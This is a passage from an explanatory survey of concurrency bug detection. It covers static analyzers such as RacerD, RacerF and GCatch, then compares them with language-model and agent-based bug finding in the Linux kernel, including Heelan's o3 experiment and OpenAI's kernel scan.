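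Blackshear and colleagues note that developers sometimes ignore even tools with few false alarms. RacerD therefore comments on a change during code review, while the developer who wrote it is still thinking about it, so the analysis had to be fast.

### One summary per method

RacerD analyzes each Java method once and stores a summary of the memory the method accesses. The class below counts visits. Because it is marked `@ThreadSafe`, RacerD assumes that several threads may call its methods at the same time. A thread that enters a `synchronized` block holds a lock until it leaves the block.

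```java
 1  @ThreadSafe
 2  class Stats {
 3      private int hits;
 4
 5      private void add() { hits++; }
 6
 7      public void serve() {
 8          synchronized (this) { add(); }
 9      }
10      public int report() { return hits; }
11
12      public static Stats startAtOne() {
13          Stats s = new Stats();
14          s.hits = 1;
15          return s;
16      }
17  }
```

For each access, the summary contains the path as the programmer wrote it, whether the access reads or writes, how many locks the thread holds, which threads may run the code, and whether the thread owns the object. A thread owns an object if it has just created it and no other thread can reach it yet.

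| Method | Access | Locks held | Owned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `add` | reads and writes `this.hits` | 0 | not known to be |
| `serve` | reads and writes `this.hits`, through `add` | 1 | not known to be |
| `report` | reads `this.hits` | 0 | not known to be |
| `startAtOne` | writes `s.hits` | 0 | yes |

The row for `serve` shows how summaries combine. When RacerD reaches the call on line 8, it copies the accesses from `add`'s summary and adds the lock that `serve` holds at that point, instead of analyzing `add` again. This works through any number of nested calls, so RacerD can find a race between two methods of one class even when the conflicting accesses are in another class many calls down.

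RacerD then compares the accesses of all methods that outside code can call, including each method with itself:

The analysis reports a pair of accesses if both have the same path, neither object is owned, at least one access is made with no locks held, at least one can run outside the app's main thread, and at least one is a write.

The write in `serve` and the read in `report` meet all five conditions, so RacerD reports them. Two threads that both call `serve` are safe because each holds a lock, and the write in `startAtOne` is safe because the object is new. RacerD never analyzes how the steps of two methods might interleave.

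Several of these rules miss races by design. When RacerD can't tell whether a thread holds a lock, it assumes that the thread does, unlike a sound analyzer. It also only counts locks, so it reports nothing if two methods protect the same field with two different locks. It misses races in which two threads reach the same object by different paths, and it never reports races on fields marked `volatile`, Java's keyword for variables that threads use to signal each other. RacerD also assumes that code doesn't run in parallel unless the code contains a sign that it does, such as a lock or an annotation.

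The team tried to close two of these gaps. One experiment tracked new objects that leak to other threads, and the other tracked different paths to the same object. Both produced too many false alarms to go into production.

### Deployment at Facebook

RacerD takes about 130 minutes to analyze the whole Facebook Android app, even on a machine much more powerful than those that check code changes. With stored summaries, it needs to analyze only the code that a change affects. For more than half of changes, the build, RacerD and several other analyzers together finish in under 12 minutes.

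For the News Feed project, a very small group of concurrency experts added `@ThreadSafe` to existing classes, read the warnings, fixed the code and ran RacerD again. They converted hundreds of classes in a few months, and scrolling performance improved by more than 5%. Benjamin Jaeger, an Android engineer, said the project would not have been tenable without Infer, the open-source analysis platform that includes RacerD.

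Developers resolved more than 2,500 of RacerD's reports before the code reached users. Blackshear and colleagues give the period for this count as over a year in one place and six months in another. The figure overstates the number of races removed, because hundreds of the changes only added annotations documenting which thread runs a method. Hundreds of others altered the code to avoid a race.

Over six months, developers fixed 50% of RacerD's reports in the same code change that had triggered them. Some of the other reports were correct, since the developer might fix the bug in a later change or its cause might lie in another team's code. To estimate how often correct reports go unfixed, Blackshear and colleagues looked at another Facebook checker, which finds values that C++ code stores but never uses. In theory it raises no false alarms, yet developers fixed only 70% of its reports. Subtracting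 the unfixed 30% from RacerD's unfixed 50% gives a false-alarm share of around 20%, and samples of ignored reports gave a similar impression.

That calculation is rough. If developers fix 70% of correct reports and no false ones, a fix rate of 50% means 71% of the reports are correct and 29% are false. Blackshear and colleagues expect the real share of false reports to be below 20%, because races originate in other people's code more often than unused values do. They say programmers and reviewers sometimes could not tell, even after hours of work, whether a report was correct, and they consider the exact share of false reports unknowable in practice.

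RacerD's developers know of only three races that the tool missed and that reached production during the News Feed conversion. All three came from programming errors in RacerD, which the developers later fixed, not from gaps they had left on purpose. This surprised them, since it is easy to write an artificial program whose races RacerD misses.

### The True Positives Theorem

RacerD had no proof that it found every race or that its reports were correct, yet few of its reports were wrong. Three of its four authors, Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, looked for a theorem that would explain why. Their paper, *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018), proves that a modified version, RacerDX, raises no false alarms on programs in an idealized language.

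A program in this language has two threads and one lock, and each method releases the lock as many times as it acquires it. The program has no global variables, its methods don't call themselves, and it never frees memory. The most important simplification is that every `if` and `while` chooses its branch at random, so any branch can always run.

RacerDX reports only accesses through stable paths. The path `x.f.g` is stable if the code never reads or assigns `x` or `x.f` separately, because then the path leads to the same memory throughout. By the theorem, two methods race from some starting state under some interleaving if they access stable paths with the same fields, at least one of them writes, and at most one holds the lock.

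The proof constructs that interleaving:

1. Start both threads with their paths leading to the same memory.
2. Take the thread that accesses this memory without the lock, and run it until just before the access. It can always get there because every branch is open to it.
3. Run the other thread until just before its own access. It cannot get stuck, because the first thread is not holding the lock.
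4. Neither thread has redirected its path, so both are now about to access the same memory, and either can go first.

The second step fails for real programs because their branches depend on values. In a Java version of the buffer handover from the C example, one thread reads the buffer only after the other has set a flag. In the idealized language the read can happen at any time, so a report on the buffer counts as correct, but in the real program it is a false alarm. Facebook's Android engineers had advised the team to concentrate on code with ordinary locks, which made up the vast majority of their product code. But Gorogiannis and colleagues found handovers and similar patterns in Litho, the library that draws the News Feed.

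The theorem guarantees that each race RacerDX reports can occur from some starting state, but the app may never call the two methods involved at the same time on the same object. The theorem also doesn't cover races that RacerDX misses.

RacerD doesn't satisfy the theorem. On five open-source Java projects, RacerDX made 10% to 57% fewer reports than RacerD, and RacerD had also made every report that RacerDX did. (RacerD made only two reports on a sixth project.) Gorogiannis and colleagues examined a sample of the reports that RacerDX dropped, and every one was a real race. Switching to RacerDX, the version with the proof, would therefore have made Facebook miss real bugs. Gorogiannis and colleagues see the theorem mainly as a guide for analyzer designers, and RacerD's developers used it that way. They added a rule that whoever owns an object also owns everything reachable through it, which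 can hide races but removes false alarms.

### RacerF and C programs

Matching paths by their spelling works less well in C, where threads often receive the address of shared data and store it under different names. RacerF, by Dacík and Vojnar, instead uses Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, for pointer analysis. It analyzes each thread in two ways, both of which treat the thread as an ordinary program running alone.

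RacerF uses two analyses. The first leaves out some possible behavior because it starts each thread with memory as it was when the thread was created and ignores what other threads write afterwards. The second adds impossible behavior by letting each thread start from any state that any thread has been in. RacerF reports races found by the first analysis and declares a program race-free only if the second finds none. If the first finds no race but the second can't rule one out, RacerF returns "unknown".

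In the first analysis, RacerF reports a race only if it can establish that the two accesses overlap, that their threads can run in parallel, and that they have no lock in common. It reports nothing if a pointer might refer to several objects, or if one object in the analysis stands for many in the program, as with memory allocated in a loop.

Suppose one thread allocates an object, stores its address in a global variable and ends, and two later threads increment the object without a lock. RacerF's first analysis does not include the allocation when it examines the later threads, so it finds no valid access to report. The second analysis includes it, and RacerF reports "unknown". Neither result is formally guaranteed, because both analyses use shortcuts that can fail.

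Dacík and Vojnar compared RacerF with other tools on the 1,029 race programs from SV-COMP, the verification competition. The times exclude runs that hit the time limit.

| Tool | Races found, of 235 | False alarms | Programs proved race-free, of 794 | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RacerF, competition version | 98 | 4 | 674 | 1,300 s |
| Goblint | 0 | 0 | 712 | 2,320 s |
| Deagle | 203 | 0 | 685 | about 10,000 s |
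| Ultimate GemCutter | 161 | 0 | 578 | about 152,000 s |

Goblint has a zero in the first column because it is designed never to confirm a race. A newer version of RacerF found 105 races with the same number of false alarms, for a precision of 96% and a recall of 45%. It took 4,620 seconds on the researchers' own machine, or about 4.5 seconds per program. Deagle, a model checker, found almost twice as many races with no false alarms, partly because many of the programs are small enough for it to unroll their loops completely. RacerF did better on five race-free programs derived from the Linux kernel. It judged each of them correctly in under two minutes, while Goblint got one right and the other tools with a positive score got none.

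A second test used 116 student programs of roughly 100 to 300 lines, in which the number of threads is not fixed. Deagle gave an answer for only 10. Of the 30 programs with a known race, RacerF reported 16, wrongly declared three race-free and left 11 undecided. Goblint, set to print its warnings, flagged 27 of the 30, but it also flagged 40 of the other 86, where RacerF flagged none. Most of those 40 warnings are probably false, but some may be real, because dynamic detectors found nearly all the known races and may have missed others. RacerF was also slower on this test, taking 688 seconds to Goblint's 41.

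RacerF is less precise on some kinds of code, and it raised 20 false alarms on the tests by Bund and colleagues. Even an analyzer designed to report only high-confidence bugs can still raise false alarms when code uses synchronization that it doesn't recognize.

### Deadlocks and blocked channels

Infer's deadlock detector, part of its starvation checker, also works with one summary per method. Meta (2022) describes the main ingredient as a set of critical pairs. A pair *(A, b)* means that the method tries to acquire lock *b* while it holds exactly the locks in *A*. Two threads with the pairs *(A₁, b₁)* and *(A₂, b₂)* can deadlock if:

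*b₁* ∈ *A₂*, *b₂* ∈ *A₁* and *A₁* ∩ *A₂* = ∅.

Each thread then waits for a lock that the other holds. In the C example, `serve` has the pair ({`lock_a`}, `lock_b`) and `close_session` has ({`lock_b`}, `lock_a`), which meets the condition. A gate lock would appear in both sets and rule out the deadlock.

*A Compositional Deadlock Detector for Android Java* proves that, in an abstract language where branches choose at random, a deadlock exists exactly when a condition on critical pairs holds. The analysis therefore finds every deadlock in that language and raises no false alarms. Neither guarantee holds for real code. Branches in real code depend on values, so the analysis can raise false alarms. To save time, Infer starts from the files in a code change and uses a heuristic to pick other methods that might deadlock with them, so it can miss a deadlock when the heuristic overlooks a method.

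The shortcut lets Infer check every change to Meta's Android apps, in codebases of hundreds of millions of lines. In two years, developers made over 200 fixes in response to its deadlock reports, a fix rate of around 54%. Meta gives no estimate of how many of the other reports were false.

Go programs have a further kind of blocking bug. Go's lightweight threads, called goroutines, often communicate through channels, which pass values from one to another. In this shortened version of a bug from Docker, a program for running software in containers, a goroutine copies some output and sends the result to its parent:

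```go
done := make(chan error)
go func() { done <- copyOutput() }()
select {
case err := <-done:
    return err
case <-ctx.Done():
    return ctx.Err()
}
```

The channel `done` has no buffer, so the sender has to wait until another goroutine receives the value. If the user cancels the task first, the parent takes the second case and returns. Nothing then receives from `done`, and the sending goroutine stays blocked forever. An analysis of lock order can't find this bug because no lock is involved.

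*Automatically Detecting and Fixing Concurrency Bugs in Go Software Systems* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents GCatch, a tool for finding such bugs. For each channel, GCatch picks out the part of the program that uses the channel, along with any locks and other channels that the channel closely depends on. It lists the paths each goroutine can take through that part and translates every combination of paths into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. Some constraints require the goroutines to reach certain operations, and the rest require those operations to block. For example, a send blocks if the channel's buffer is full and no receive is paired with it.

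In the Docker example, the buffer has size 0 and contains 0 values, so it counts as full. The solver finds an order in which the parent returns before the goroutine sends, and GCatch reports the bug. Creating the channel with `make(chan error, 1)` gives it room for one value and fixes the bug.

GCatch found 149 new bugs of this type in 21 Go applications and raised 51 false alarms, so about 26% of its reports were wrong. Developers had fixed 125 of the bugs by the time of publication. Some errors come from loops. If GCatch can't determine how often a loop repeats, it follows the loop at most twice and may miscount the values sent, which can cause both false alarms and missed bugs. GCatch is also far too slow to run on every code change, as RacerD does. It took 25.6 hours to analyze Kubernetes, which has more than three million lines of code, and found 15 of the bugs there.

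### What fixed reports leave open

A count of fixed reports shows that developers found a tool useful, but it doesn't measure recall. Blackshear and colleagues counted a race as missed only if someone noticed it in production and traced it to its cause, which is unlikely to happen with a race that crashes one phone in a million. Gong and colleagues found that concurrency bugs in the Linux kernel can go unnoticed for years, much longer than RacerD had been in use. Kernel code differs from app code, but finding only three missed races in such a short time is still weak evidence that RacerD missed few.

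There is also direct evidence that RacerD's deliberate gaps cause it to miss real races. In SGTPuzzles, an Android collection of puzzle games, RacerD found no races until the researchers marked the main classes `@ThreadSafe`. It then reported 18, all real. Another Infer checker relies on programmers' notes about which lock protects which field, and it can find races where the code holds the wrong lock. Facebook's developers made 382 fixes in response to that checker in a year, though it's unclear how many of those bugs RacerD would have missed.

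RacerD's defenders can argue that a sound analyzer's longer list of warnings may contain few additional bugs, although people who build sound analyzers object that a clean result from a tool like RacerD proves nothing about the code. Blackshear and colleagues compared RacerD with Chord, a Java analyzer from 2006 designed to miss no races except those involving a few language features. On eight programs, Chord raised at least three times as many warnings. The largest program took Chord an hour and 47 minutes and RacerD 21.5 seconds. In `weblech`, a tool for downloading websites, only 6 of Chord's 30 warnings were real bugs. RacerD made nine reports, all correct. They were those six bugs and three races that Chord had missed.

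However, the researchers checked the reports by hand for only two of the eight programs. In the second, Chord also flagged many races that RacerD did not, but these appeared to be harmless. The researchers did not check whether the warnings that only Chord raised in the other six were real. There could be many such warnings, since in one of the six, only 11% of the lines that Chord flagged also appeared in RacerD's reports.

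In 2016, Blackshear and colleagues set aside the goal of proving that a program has no races. But they call it an open problem whether an analyzer can do this and still match RacerD in speed, scale and the usefulness of its reports.

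## The case for language models as bug finders

Sound analyzers and those that give fewer warnings, like RacerD, both apply fixed rules about locks, threads and memory. A programmer reviewing the same code also looks at variable names, comments, and how similar code elsewhere uses the same lock. Language models can use these clues too. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, argues that models are much more like a human code auditor than like abstract interpretation or fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. People who favor models also point to the bugs that models have found in the Linux kernel since 2025, which years of reviews, tests and analysis tools had missed.

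### Names, comments and intentions

In the example program with the web session, the name `hits_lock` and the comment on line 8 indicate which lock protects `hits`. According to another comment, the threads hand over the buffer through `ready`. A lockset analyzer ignores this and reports the buffer as a suspected race. A model can use the comment as a hint, check that `serve` fills the buffer before it sets the flag, and correctly conclude that the handover is safe.

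The programmer's intentions matter even more for bugs that no rule about locks can define. For example, the version of the program that takes a lock separately for checking, using and releasing the session has an atomicity violation but no data race. Recognizing the bug requires knowing that the programmer wanted the result of the check on line 16 to still hold on line 17. A model might infer this because its training data contain many similar checks. Atomicity violations like this one made up half of the kernel bugs that Gong and colleagues classified, so an approach that can find them has a large advantage over one that looks only for data races.

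Names and comments can mislead a model because they describe what somebody intended, which may differ from what the code does. If a programmer changed `ready` from an atomic variable to a plain `int` and forgot to update the comment, the comment would still describe a safe handover, but the code would have a race. A model that trusted the comment would miss the race, while a lockset analyzer would report it because it ignores comments.

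Language models are also easier to apply. Many analyzers need code that compiles, along with descriptions of how the libraries it calls behave. A language model can take a single function, a driver for hardware that nobody on the team owns, or a half-finished patch. It still has to infer what the missing parts do, and mistakes there lead to incorrect reports.

### From a single question to an agent

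The simplest way to use a model is to paste in some code and ask whether it has a concurrency bug. The answer depends on which code the model gets. Given only `serve`, lines 15 to 28, the model can detect that the function uses a global pointer without a lock, but not whether another thread ever frees the session. The full 53 lines contain all the information it needs. In a program of a million lines, somebody has to decide which code to include.

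One can also ask the model to reason step by step before it gives a verdict. Newer models such as OpenAI's o3 do this by default. With the whole example program as input, good reasoning might go like this:

1. `serve` uses the session on lines 16 and 17, and `close_session` frees it on line 34.
2. `main` creates both threads before it waits for either, so they can run at the same time.
3. `serve` takes its first lock on line 18, and `close_session` has released its only lock by line 33, so no lock separates these lines.
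4. `close_session` can therefore free the session between lines 16 and 17.

These are roughly the steps of a lockset analysis, but the model may get any of them wrong. For instance, it might treat `hits_lock` as protecting the `free` because the lock appears just above it.

A model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeated sampling uses this by running the prompt many times and collecting every bug that any run reports. Each run gets the same 53 lines, without the answers from earlier runs. This gives the model several chances to find the `free`, but it doesn't help if the `free` is in a file that the prompt leaves out.

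An agent can look for the missing file on its own. It might start from `serve`, search the project for every other use of `sess` and find line 34 in whichever file contains it. To test its suspicion, it could add a one-second pause between lines 16 and 17 and a two-second pause between lines 34 and 35, compile the program with ThreadSanitizer and run it. `close_session` then frees the session well before `serve` writes to it, and ThreadSanitizer reports a use-after-free. If the agent suspected the buffer instead, no arrangement of pauses would produce a report about it. That would be a good reason to drop the claim, though it wouldn't prove the buffer safe.

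### How o3 found a bug in Linux's file server

The best-documented case of a model finding a concurrency bug dates from May 2025 and involved no agent. Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol, and had already found a use-after-free bug there by hand (CVE-2025-37778). When a client logs in through Kerberos and its session is already valid, the server frees the object that describes the session's user. The code seems to rely on the server then either creating a new user object or never touching the old one, but neither is certain. Heelan used this known bug to test o3, then a new model.

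Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated system, so he selected the input code by a rule that a program could apply. The input was about 3,300 lines long and consisted of the code that handles session setup, the functions it calls to a depth of three levels, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. In the prompt, Heelan asked for use-after-free bugs, explained what ksmbd does and what kinds of attack it faces, and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. He had not tested whether this last instruction helps.

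Heelan ran this prompt 100 times on o3 and compared the results with those from two Anthropic models. In another 100 runs, he gave o3 the code for all SMB commands at once.

| Model | Input | Runs that found the known bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

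On the smaller input, o3 also concluded in 66 runs that the code had no bug, and it made 28 false reports. With the correct reports, those figures add up to 102, perhaps because a couple of runs contained more than one report. Either 76% or 78% of all reports were wrong, depending on whether the right number of false reports is 26 or 28.

There are too few hits to establish the two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7 that Heelan describes. Eight hits in 100 runs is consistent with a true hit rate of about 4% to 15%, and three hits with a rate of about 1% to 8%. The drop from eight hits to one with the longer input is harder to attribute to chance, and it fits Heelan's remark that models get worse as the input grows.

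But the runs on the longer input also turned up something new. While reading the other reports, Heelan came across a bug that the manual audit had missed. It is in the code that logs a user out:

```c
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

Version 3.0 of the SMB protocol lets two connections share a session, so one connection can log out while the other is still working:

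| Step | Request on connection 2 | Logoff on connection 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | finds the session and keeps a pointer to it | |
| 2 | | waits until connection 1 has no other requests running |
| 3 | | frees `sess->user` |
| 4 | uses `sess->user`, which points to freed memory | |

This is almost the same bug as the one in the example program, but two precautions in the kernel code make it harder to notice. The server counts the requests using a session and keeps the session object until none of them needs it. The logoff code also waits for running requests to finish. But the count doesn't protect the user object inside the session, and the logoff code waits only for requests on one connection. The report from o3 explained both problems.

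A lockset analyzer that could handle this code would probably flag the same two accesses, since no lock protects both. But it would also flag them if the logoff code waited for every connection, because waiting for requests to finish isn't locking. Telling the real bug from that false alarm requires understanding what the wait is for and which requests it leaves out.

The new bug received the identifier CVE-2025-37899. Its official description, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), confirms that another thread may still be using the user object when the logoff code frees it. Heelan knew of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding a bug of this kind.

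The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's proposed fix for the Kerberos bug, which was to set the pointer to NULL right after the `free`. The logoff code already does that and is still vulnerable, because another thread can use the pointer between the two steps. Heelan reread o3's reports on the Kerberos bug and found that some contained the same mistake, while others explained why the fix was insufficient.

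Heelan doesn't give the number of runs that reported the new bug, so its hit rate is unknown. The 8% hit rate is for the Kerberos bug, which can apparently be triggered without overlapping requests. Heelan estimates that the runs on the longer input produced about one correct report for every 50 wrong ones.

### What repeated runs gain and cost

Heelan's figures make it possible to work out what repeated sampling can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that a single run reports a particular bug. The run then misses the bug with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

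*chance that at least one of n runs reports the bug* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a run produces *f* false reports on average, *n* runs produce *n* × *f*. On the smaller input, *p* was about 0.08 and *f* about 0.28:

| Runs | Chance of finding the bug | Expected correct reports | Expected false reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.8 | 3 |
| 20 | 81% | 1.6 | 6 |
| 36 | 95% | 2.9 | 10 |
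| 100 | over 99.9% | 8 | 28 |

A model that misses a bug 92% of the time is therefore still almost certain to find it in 36 runs, if someone reads about ten false reports. Going from 36 runs to 100 raises the chance of success by less than five percentage points and adds about 18 false reports. Some of those will be duplicates, so grouping similar reports leaves fewer to check.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the hit rate. At the 1% that o3 achieved on the longer input, 36 runs would find the bug only 30% of the time, and reaching 95% would take 299 runs. At a 50% hit rate, five runs would be enough. It therefore makes sense to improve the model or choose its input better before adding runs. A developer's August 2025 post, quoted on Intruder's vulnerability tracker, describes a tool, Slice, that selects the relevant code automatically. With Slice, OpenAI's GPT-5 could reliably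 find the Kerberos bug again.

For some tasks, such as arithmetic problems, people run a model several times and accept the most common answer. That would have failed here, because the most common answer was that the code had no bug. A person or an automated test has to check the rare answers too.

The formula also overstates the benefit of repeated sampling when bugs differ in difficulty. Suppose a model finds one bug in 16% of runs and another in none. Its average hit rate is 8%, for which the table gives a 95% chance of success after 36 runs. In fact, the model will almost certainly find the first bug in those runs but will never find the second, so it finds only half of the bugs however many runs are added. More runs may not help at all if a bug depends on a function that the prompt leaves out or on a kernel rule that the model has wrong.

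### OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of a much larger search. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user of a computer become root, the account with full control over it. The agents ran on GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI specialized for security work. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes how they divided the work:

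1. Scout agents went through millions of lines of code and picked out the parts most worth auditing.
2. Analyst agents read those parts closely and flagged suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to trigger each suspected flaw there.
4. Further agents tested which of the confirmed flaws gave root access and drafted patches for people to review.

The scouts choose which code the model should read, a task Heelan did by hand. The triage agents deal with the false reports. A reader of o3's output had to judge from the text alone which reports were right, but if an agent triggers a flaw on a running kernel, the flaw is real, even if the model made mistakes while finding it.

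The system reproduced 1,724 flaws and demonstrated root access with 948 of them. People then reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them to the kernel's maintainers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The run cost about $1.2 million in model usage fees. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 for each flaw that gave root access. The average across all 1,724 flaws is about $700. These averages include the cost of unsuccessful leads, but not the pay of the people who built the system and reviewed its findings.

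Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. This makes the run somewhat less impressive as a series of discoveries, but it is also a sign that the agents were finding the same real flaws as other researchers.

The totals combine flaws of every type, so we can't tell from them what share were concurrency bugs. Even 5% of the 1,724 would be 86, a large number next to the 200 that Gong and colleagues collected from five years of kernel fixes. But a system like this may find concurrency bugs less easily than other bugs. An agent needs the right input to trigger an ordinary memory error, but to trigger a race it also needs the right interleaving, so it may have to try many times or control the scheduler, as the agent in *REINS* does. Some bugs, including nearly half of those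 that Gong and colleagues studied, also depend on hardware that Syzbot's virtual machines lack. If OpenAI's virtual machines had similar limits, the triage agents could not have confirmed many concurrency bugs that the analysts had correctly identified.

Kernel bugs in general also appear to be hard to reproduce. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an agent system called K-Repro on 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. K-Repro received the patch for each bug, which shows where the bug was and usually a good deal about its cause, but it reproduced only a little over half of them. Models have improved since then, but a system that discards every suspected bug it can't reproduce probably still discards many real ones.

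Developers accept this loss to avoid large numbers of false reports. In 2026, Google released Mantis, an open-source set of agents that find, confirm, reproduce and fix vulnerabilities. According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), Google built it because ordinary AI code scanning produced too many false positives and invented vulnerabilities. In effect, both companies have made the same tradeoff as RacerD's developers, preferring a shorter list of reports that people can trust.

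### Old bugs in heavily used code

Supporters of language models also point to the age of the bugs. Anthropic reports that many of the bugs its Mythos Preview model found had been in the code for ten or twenty years. The oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27.

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a 15-year-old bug in Linux kernel code that other programs rely on for their locks. The kernel's futex mechanism puts threads to sleep while they wait for a lock and wakes them afterwards. The example program uses it whenever one thread calls `pthread_mutex_lock` while another holds the lock. If a high-priority thread has to wait for a lower-priority thread to release a lock, the kernel can temporarily raise the holder's priority so that it finishes sooner. CyberInsider traces GhostLock to the locking code behind this feature.

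A programmer introduced the bug in 2011 while reworking that code, and the fix came in April 2026 with Linux 7.1, according to Privacy Guides' *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover* (2026). In between, it affected every major Linux distribution and could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Google paid a $92,337 reward to the researchers at Nebula Security who discovered it.

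The Hacker News (2026) credits VEGA, an automated tool, with finding GhostLock, and lists it among several serious kernel bugs that such tools uncovered in 2026. The affected code was old and in constant use, but few people had reread it in years. That may explain much of the tools' success. Human reviewers spend most of their time on new changes, while an agent can reread the whole kernel for a known price.

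GhostLock is at best suggestive evidence that language models can find concurrency bugs. A bug in the code that implements locks can be an ordinary logic error, unrelated to how threads interleave. An automated tool may also combine a language model with other kinds of analysis, in which case the model is only partly responsible for finding the bug.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a much simpler method with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. AI Beat (2026) describes a short script that went through the kernel's source files one at a time, telling the model that each file probably contained a bug and asking for a vulnerability. Carlini otherwise needed only a way to stop the model from reporting the same bugs again. Older versions of Claude found far fewer bugs with this method.

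One of Carlini's finds was a 23-year-old buffer overflow in Linux's NFS file server, which doesn't require a second thread. mathewsachin (2026) lists four other confirmed bugs. One is a use-after-free in ksmbd that occurs when a client disconnects, a kind of bug that often involves several threads. The other three are an out-of-bounds read, a missing check on the options of a futex call, and a mix-up between signed and unsigned numbers. These bugs show that models can find old kernel bugs, but they are little evidence of how well models handle interleavings.

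By that time Carlini also had hundreds of possible bugs that nobody had checked. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* identifies manual checking as the bottleneck. Carlini didn't want to send unchecked reports to the kernel's maintainers, who may also have to deal with automated patch reviews from systems such as Sashiko. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a program to reduce this burden on open-source projects. Security engineers in the program review a model's findings before the maintainers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

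The age of these bugs is weaker evidence against static analyzers than it may appear. By the time a model searches the kernel, other tools and reviewers have already removed the bugs they are good at finding. The remaining bugs are the ones they missed, so any new method with different strengths will find something. A fairer comparison would also run the older tools on code that models had already searched.

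### Successes without a count of misses

Skeptics object that these are all counts of successes. Nobody knows how many bugs were in the code that OpenAI's agents searched, so the 1,724 confirmed flaws could be most of them or a small fraction. A company that publishes the bugs a model found has no list of the ones the model missed, and researchers who try a model and find nothing rarely write about it.

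Heelan's experiment is the exception because it began with a known bug and counted every run. On the smaller input, o3 missed the bug in 92 of 100 runs. Readers would not have known this miss rate if Heelan had published only the discovery of the logoff bug.

There are signs that language models have missed other bugs. Days before the news of GhostLock, researchers disclosed Bad Epoll, a kernel bug in the same stretch of code where Mythos had found a related flaw, as The Hacker News points out. Mythos may have found both, but credit for one bug doesn't mean the surrounding code has no others. Similarly, a message on Openwall's (2026) security mailing list names three other recent futex bugs with the same severity score as GhostLock, and at least one was among Carlini's five. Finding that bug did not lead Carlini's search to GhostLock, but the two are in different parts of the locking code,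 and a method that starts from single files may have had little chance of connecting them.

In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), a researcher who used AI to help find a kernel bug calls it useful for working quickly but describes "clear blind spots" and a lack of reasoning ability. This is one person's impression, and benchmarks with known answers are a better measure of where models fail.

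Supporters can reply that every bug finder run on real code has unknown recall. RacerD's developers didn't know how many races it missed either, but Facebook's engineers still had good reason to fix the ones it reported. A maintainer who receives a reproduced bug and a working patch is better off even if other bugs remain in the file. For someone who wants to fix as many bugs as possible on a fixed budget, the cost per confirmed bug matters more than recall.

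Researchers can also estimate recall without knowing every bug. They can take the flaws that other people found independently during the same period and check how many the model also found. If OpenAI's agents had found 80 of 100 such flaws, that would suggest a recall of around 80%, at least for the kinds of flaw that people also notice. Fadilpašić instead reports how many of the flaws OpenAI's agents found were already known to others, as a share of the total, which would be compatible with either high or low recall.

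The missing number matters most when someone wants to know whether code is safe. Suppose that half of all pieces of code like Heelan's smaller input contain a bug of this kind. On the buggy half, o3 reports no bug in 66% of runs. If it also makes a false report in 28% of runs on clean code, it reports no bug in the other 72%. The probability that code contains a bug after o3 reports none is then 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.72), or 48%, so a single clean report lowers the estimated risk by only two percentage points. Models have become much stronger since o3, but how much further a clean report lowers the risk today depends on how often they miss real bugs and how often they flag safe code, and neither rate can be calculated from a count of confirmed bugs.

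## The case for combining models with analyzers

Analyzers and language models tend to make different mistakes, so a system with both can use each to check the other. In the example program with the web session, a model can recognize that the buffer handover is safe when a lockset analyzer wrongly flags it. The analyzer can catch the mistake if a model treats `hits_lock` as protecting the session.

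Combined systems differ mainly in what makes the final decision. This matters because, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, confirming a bug takes only one execution in which it happens, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every execution that could trigger the bug. Somebody loses time on a false report when a model wrongly confirms a bug, but if the model wrongly dismisses a warning, a real bug drops off the list, usually with a plausible explanation.

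| Suspects come from | Final decision rests with | Errors that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an analyzer | a model | bugs the analyzer missed; real bugs the model dismisses |
| an analyzer | an analyzer, run on a small program that a model wrote | bugs the small program leaves out |
| a model, working on code that an analyzer has cut down | a solver | bugs lost in the cutting; wrong constraints |
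| a rule that a model derived from an old bug | an analyzer that applies the rule | bugs unlike the old one; safe code that fits the rule |
| an analyzer or a model | a test run | real bugs the run fails to trigger |

### Models that filter warnings

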